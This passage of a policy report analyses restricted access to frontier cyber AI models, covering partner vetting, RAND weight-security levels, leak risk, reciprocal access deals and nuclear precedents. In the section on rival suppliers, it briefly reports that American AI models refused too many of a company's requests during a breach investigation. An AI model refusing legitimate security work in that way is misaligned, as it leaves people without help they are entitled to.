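Anthropic verifies applicants' identities and, for the upper tiers, asks for evidence of their security work, such as certificates or test reports. But for controls like background checks and managed devices, it asks applicants to attest that they have them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examined security rules in seven settings, including the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that these rules work less well when verification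 or enforcement is weak. Its recommendations concern AI developers, but the reasoning applies to partners too, since a bank that is behind on its background checks may be tempted to say it has finished them.

Outside audits are expensive and slow, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may not be able to afford one. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the requirements to the risk. For a restricted model, that would mean auditing the partners with the fewest safeguards or the longest lists of flaws and accepting an attestation from the rest.

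Partners and the public also need some way to check the developer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only what the companies promise, so low scores don't show that their security is poor. But many of the promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

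### Weights on a partner's machines

Login controls and monitoring depend on hosted access. If a partner holds the weights, the developer can't end a leak, so preventing theft matters far more. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, each meant to protect against a more capable attacker than the last. The report drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, so the levels reflect informed judgement, not measured rates of theft.

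Levels 1 and 2 are meant to stop less capable attackers. Level 3 is meant to stop dishonest insiders and well-organised outside hackers. It allows fewer people to reach the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 is meant to stop most routine operations by leading state hackers. It bans personal devices near the weights and uses hardware to protect the monitoring logs. Both measures would have hindered the Trenchant manager, who used a portable drive and could see his network's logs.

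Level 4 also limits how fast data can leave the system. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, while its text answers are tiny by comparison. At 100 kilobytes a second, which is plenty for text, copying one terabyte would take almost four months. Some experts thought this limit extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many staff should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

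Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It requires a completely isolated network for the weights except when the model is in use, supervision of everyone who enters, and eight independent layers of protection. RAND wrote in 2024 that this level was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements.

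Strong security at a developer's own data centre offers little protection if a partner keeps a second copy of the weights under weaker security, because a thief will go for the easier copy. RAND makes this point about extra copies in general. Each partner with the weights therefore has to meet the developer's own standard, which few companies could afford. Partners would also have to accept slower work and, at the highest security levels, redesign parts of their data centres.

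A partner that runs the weights may also learn how the model was built. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that this kind of know-how is harder to contain than weights, because people can pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

#### OpenAI and Los Alamos

The clearest public example of model weights on a government's machines is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. In January 2025 the laboratory announced a partnership to "install" OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that Microsoft would help deploy them. A computer on a classified network normally cannot reach OpenAI's public service, which supports a press account that OpenAI delivered the weights by hand.

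OpenAI says the national laboratories have about 15,000 scientists in total, though probably only some of those at the three laboratories that share Venado have accounts. Scientists can use the model without being able to copy its weights, so the risk of theft depends mostly on the administrators who can access the weights file. Neither the number of these administrators nor the RAND security level that Venado would meet seems to be public.

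The arrangement is also a weak precedent for restricted models, because OpenAI already sold o3 to the public. Giving a laboratory the weights of a model like Mythos 5 would be a much bigger step.

If a developer takes two weeks to cut off outsiders with hosted access, defenders lose about two weeks of lead time. If the weights are stolen at a random point in a six-month lead time, defenders lose an average of 13 weeks. By the simple model's rough estimate, a partner with the weights would therefore have to leak six or seven times less often than one with hosted access for the expected harm to be the same. A classified network may well reduce theft by hackers on the internet that much. It is much less certain to do so for theft by a trusted administrator, since the Trenchant thefts also came from a network with no outside connection.

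## Whether reciprocal deals push toward general release

Even if a developer reduces the risk of a leak from each partner, it can still face pressure to admit more partners. Reciprocal deals, in which partners give something in return for access, may add to that pressure until everyone has access to the model.

Unlike general release, however, adding partners leaves the developer in control of who has access. After Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 200, it could still turn away the next applicant and close any partner's account. It put Fable 5 on general release but gave only partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have put its most permissive cyber model on general release. The lowest tier of Anthropic's verification programme comes closest to general release, since it accepts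 individuals and has no default limit on users. Even if that tier grew to many thousands of people, Anthropic would know who they were and could remove them.

### How a deal could widen access

A partner can gain access to a restricted model by offering something the model supplier's country needs. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) gives examples: the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips; Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and the Gulf states have capital and energy. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that credible export controls on frontier AI cannot work without such countries. Their bargaining power is limited because none of them has everything needed to build a leading model, and because the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it tries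 to develop the same capabilities at home.

Allies could also threaten to pool their chips, talent and energy in their own project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks this threat gives them some influence over Washington but calls such a project "very much a second-best alternative". Japan and South Korea, for instance, rely on the United States for their defence.

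A partner that provides test results in exchange for access can affect general release more directly than one that provides chips, because the developer may conclude from the results that release is safe. In 2019, for example, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full GPT-2 model because of one partner's results.

Each admission can also weaken the reason for refusing the next applicant. Suppose a supplier admits a Dutch bank with an excellent security team. A Belgian bank with a slightly smaller team then asks why it can't join, and after that a Portuguese bank with a smaller one still. Each step is small, but the twentieth bank may be one the supplier would have rejected at the start. Published minimum standards would help the supplier stop, because it could point to a requirement the applicant doesn't meet.

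A government that is refused a model can turn to a rival supplier. Axios reported in July that the European Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. Governments can also use models with freely available weights, and many of these models are Chinese. Five US senators gave two examples in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). After Anthropic's models were suspended in June, the share price of a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions roughly doubled. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company used a Chinese model to investigate because the American ones refused too many of its requests.

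The share price reflects what investors expected and doesn't measure how many customers switched. According to the German Marshall Fund, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A threat to switch is therefore more convincing from a customer that wants ordinary programming help than from one that wants the best tool for finding flaws. When the threat is convincing, a supplier that refuses access loses the customer and prevents little misuse.

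Finally, restricting a model protects less once many partners have it. In the simple model of leaks, each new partner adds less than the one before to the chance of at least one leak. A supplier with thousands of partners might conclude that its AI model has probably leaked already and that restriction now mostly burdens honest users. This could be wrong, because a leak to a few hobbyists does far less harm than giving the same model to every criminal who wants it.

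### What keeps the circle closed

Partners may want access to stay limited. A security company with Mythos can offer its clients a service that competitors can't match, and it loses that advantage when competitors get access too. The US government, which uses Mythos itself, opposed an expansion of access in April, partly because it feared slower service. In September it reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them.

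Developers also keep some valuable abilities for themselves when they release a model generally. *A Fable about the future of power*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes how Anthropic's researchers use Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on new models, while safeguards in Fable, which is on general release, stop customers from doing the same. Anthropic said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode America's lead. A company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would build the same safeguards, so they don't show which motive mattered more.

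Wider access to a hosted model also isn't permanent, because the supplier can withdraw it, the same day if a partner proves unsuitable. Chicago Policy Review compares this with arms exports. An ally that buys a fighter aircraft gets a largely fixed product, but the supplier of a hosted model can keep changing what the model does and who may use it.

But each withdrawal gives other partners a reason to look elsewhere. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) writes that the June suspension confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". Three days after the suspension began, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), which contains proposals for European digital autonomy.

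Deals can also require partners to prevent further spread. Chicago Policy Review proposes that allies with the best access commit to common security standards, incident reporting, checks on end users and limits on passing the technology on. In return, they would get protection against abrupt withdrawal of access. A careless partner could lose these benefits.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to defenders first could become a norm for dangerous capabilities. CEPS presents this as the optimistic possibility, and it depends on developers elsewhere choosing to restrict their models in the same way.

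### Two suppliers that both widen

Competition can push two suppliers toward wider access even when both would prefer to restrict it. Suppose they have similar cyber models, and each decides whether to limit access to a small group of partners or admit thousands. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each supplier, counting revenue, reputation and the risk of causing harm. Supplier A's number comes first.

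| | B restricts | B widens |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A widens | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restricts, A gets 3 by restricting and 4 by widening, because it wins the customers that B turns away. If B widens, A gets 1 by restricting and 2 by widening. So A does better by widening, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both widen and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by restricting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

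An informal understanding might hold for a while if the suppliers face the choice repeatedly. Suppose each restricts access until the other widens it, and after that both widen it for good. A supplier that breaks the understanding gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If p is the chance that another round follows, the average number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so a supplier loses more than it gains on average when p is above one half. In practice, p falls as other developers catch up. A supplier that expects a third company to release a similar model next month has little reason to keep restricting its own.

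An enforceable common rule changes the result. If a regulator imposes a penalty worth more than 1 on any supplier that widens release without permission, restricting becomes the better choice whatever the other supplier does. With a penalty of 1.5, a supplier whose rival restricts gets 2.5 by widening release and 3 by restricting. If the rival widens release, the supplier gets 0.5 by doing the same and 1 by restricting. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, the penalty has to be worth more than 2.

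The rule has to cover both suppliers. If it covers only A, B can widen access and get 4 while A gets only 1. American rules have this weakness when foreign developers publish their models' weights. The White House's August framework has a similar weakness within the United States, because it doesn't restrict open models after their release.

The numbers measure only the benefit to suppliers, not to the public. If wide access mainly protects hospitals and water companies, a rule that keeps both suppliers at 3 could leave everyone else worse off. Better safeguards could also make widening access safe enough that both suppliers got 3.5 by doing it. Competition would then lead them to a better result than restriction, and they would need no rule against widening access.

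The German Marshall Fund reports that, around the time of the June suspension, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly urged G7 leaders to set up an American-led coalition with binding standards, including for access to advanced models. One would expect companies caught in the dilemma to want common rules, but companies that already lead the market may also like rules that burden newcomers.

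The US government can already penalise developers, as it did Anthropic in June, but nobody outside government can predict when it will. The five senators asked it for criteria that would ensure "consistent, risk-based treatment across developers with comparable capabilities". They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers to Chinese models. In the example, an unpredictable penalty may stop both suppliers from widening release but send their customers to a third supplier that the rule doesn't cover.

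### Trading access for commitments

Several proposals would use access to limit the spread of dangerous AI. Belfield's proposal concerns chips rather than models. Countries would agree to sell the most advanced AI chips only to states that follow international safety standards for training AI, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check compliance. States that were denied chips could regain access by complying later.

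Chips suit this kind of bargain because they go out of date within a few years, so a country can't accept one delivery and then ignore its promises. Belfield also notes that many steps in chipmaking involve only one to three companies. He accepts that the scheme would encourage smuggling and could look like an unfair division between those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might share the benefits of AI, proposes a trade in which Washington would give allies monitored access to private frontier models in return for steps at home against the spread of AI weapons. The supplier could provide a model one to three generations behind its best, limit the model to a narrow task, slow it down, or offer hosted access that it can end at any time. The essay distinguishes this trade from "power-sharing", which significantly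 strengthens the recipient relative to the provider and includes unmonitored access to the best models.

Reciprocal deals would probably widen partner access while discouraging general release. Any country that accepted the duties could expect to be admitted, so dozens of governments might gain access. But a supplier can offer access as a reward only while others lack it. If it gave everyone the same model, partners would have no reason to fulfill their duties, and those that had already taken on burdensome ones might feel cheated.

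The harder problem is trust, because the supplier's power to end access makes the deal safer for the supplier but less attractive to the partner, which may have to give up something it can't easily recover. A country that closed its own AI programme in return for hosted access could lose both. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests moving in small, reversible steps, agreeing penalties in advance and building a record of kept promises. For example, an ally could tighten its cloud computing rules in return for a year's guaranteed access, and both sides could then decide whether to go further. The US government damaged its record in June, when it cut off allies along with everyone else.

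### Two nuclear precedents

In July 1958 the United States and Britain signed an agreement to exchange secret information about nuclear weapons. They had worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress ended that cooperation, and Britain built its own bomb. By 1958 Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, and Congress had changed the law to allow more sharing with allies that had made substantial progress themselves. Under the agreement, neither country may pass on what it receives to a third country without the other's permission.

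No other country has joined the US-UK nuclear agreement in more than sixty years, so a close reciprocal deal doesn't have to spread. Both countries had secrets worth trading and an interest in protecting them. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Eisenhower administration moved toward more nuclear sharing with other allies and the Kennedy administration retreated from it. But countries excluded from sharing still built weapons. Britain did so after 1946, and France tested its first bomb in 1960.

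The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country has joined, uses reciprocity to widen access. Article IV recognises the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. In return, members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. Article III restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

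Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles the general release of Fable 5 more than the growth of Glasswing, because every country that accepts the conditions gets the civilian technology, while a few keep the weapons. The weakness is that civilian and weapons technology overlap. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The overlap is even greater in cybersecurity, where people can use the same description of a flaw to repair a program or attack it.

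Hardware and nuclear material are also easier to track than software. Inspectors can weigh uranium and find that a kilogram is missing, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires huge, visible data centres, which inspectors can monitor. Such monitoring can help limit who trains the next model, but it doesn't help a supplier find a stolen copy of an existing one.

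The supplier can record every request made through hosted access, so a clause against passing access on, like the one in the 1958 agreement, is easier to enforce for logins than for weights or saved answers. Zelikow and colleagues are cautious about nuclear comparisons in general. They point out that companies, not governments, still control the AI, and they think it is too early to formalise a division between countries with it and countries without it.

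### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a recent test of whether countries that provide supplies get access to models in return. The US State Department launched the initiative in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

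The United States had a strong reason to want these partners, since China does about 80% of the world's rare-earth refining. Jacob Helberg, the official who created Pax Silica, said the goal was "to make America the arsenal of AI in this century", according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). The declaration is not binding. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

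The EU announced that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, when no Anthropic customer could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives supply chains, business opportunities and economic security as the reasons for signing, and doesn't mention access to restricted models. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again.

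Members were not exempt from the June order either. It barred citizens of Japan, which had signed at the start, as well as citizens of Canada, which was not a member. When The National asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative replied that technological dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (*At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

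India got a somewhat better answer from American officials, who assured it that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to S. Krishnan, who led its delegation to the Pax Silica summit in June. Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, relies on Krishnan's account, and no written guarantee appears to be public. The assurance is about keeping access, so it would not help India obtain a model it didn't already have.

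The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, but this is weak evidence that signing Pax Silica helped the EU get access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, more than three weeks before the EU signed, that Anthropic had decided to admit ENISA to Glasswing. Joining Pax Silica may have helped to end the delay, but none of the reports says so.

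Governments had other reasons to join Pax Silica, such as investment and more secure supplies. They also kept their options open. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that could gain from such hedging, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Bean warns that Pax Silica will struggle if its partners see no clear benefits. They may still demand models in return for their cooperation, but in 2026 the United States won their support without providing any.

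### What came before each widening in 2026

If reciprocal deals drive general release, a deal should come before each widening of access and be among the reasons given for it. The record for 2026 is mixed.

| Widening | What came before it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers access to thousands of defenders (April) | Anthropic's launch of Glasswing a week earlier | Verified defenders should have access without OpenAI choosing them one by one |
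| Anthropic adds about 150 partners (June) | OpenAI's expansions, partners' reports of flaws, talks with the US government, plans for a stock market listing | Securing the world's most important software |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone (June) | Extra work on safeguards, plans for a stock market listing | The safeguards were now strong enough |
| Fable 5 returns to everyone (July) | A new safeguard and Anthropic's commitments to the US government | The government had lifted its controls |

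The case that competition led to wider access is strongest for April. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) describes OpenAI's expansion as an answer to Mythos. The timing fits, but OpenAI had started its programme in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so competition may have affected the date of the expansion more than the policy. By the time Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, any customer could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI said was already giving security teams powerful capabilities. Anthropic had less of a lead to protect than in April, although it didn't give this as a reason for expanding.

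Revenue is a more plausible motive for the general release of Fable 5 than for the addition of 150 partners. 9to5Mac points out that Anthropic announced the new partners one day after making its plans for a stock market listing public, but a paid product for every customer offers much more income than a small partner programme. Anthropic has cited neither revenue nor fear of a rival, but this is weak evidence against either motive, because it would be unlikely to mention them when explaining a safety decision.

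The stated reason for releasing Fable 5 is better safeguards, and Anthropic's extra work on them in the month before the release supports this. The safeguards may also have made a profitable release acceptable, in which case both safeguards and profit mattered to the decision.

Reciprocity had a clearer role in admitting partners than in general release. Anthropic's new partners had to meet its security requirements before they could use the model, and the first group's reports of flaws showed that access was useful. Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after it announced the 150 new partners. On the day of that announcement, 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic expected to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. Pressure from the new partners is therefore very unlikely to have caused the release, because the company was already planning it.

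The return of Fable 5 is the one case in which a deal came directly before general access. Anthropic, the supplier, promised the government early access to new models, staff and computing power, and the government lifted its controls. The deal let Anthropic resume selling a model that had been public three weeks earlier, and Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners. Still, the case suggests that developers have something to offer governments in return for permission to release a model, even when no partner has asked for the release.
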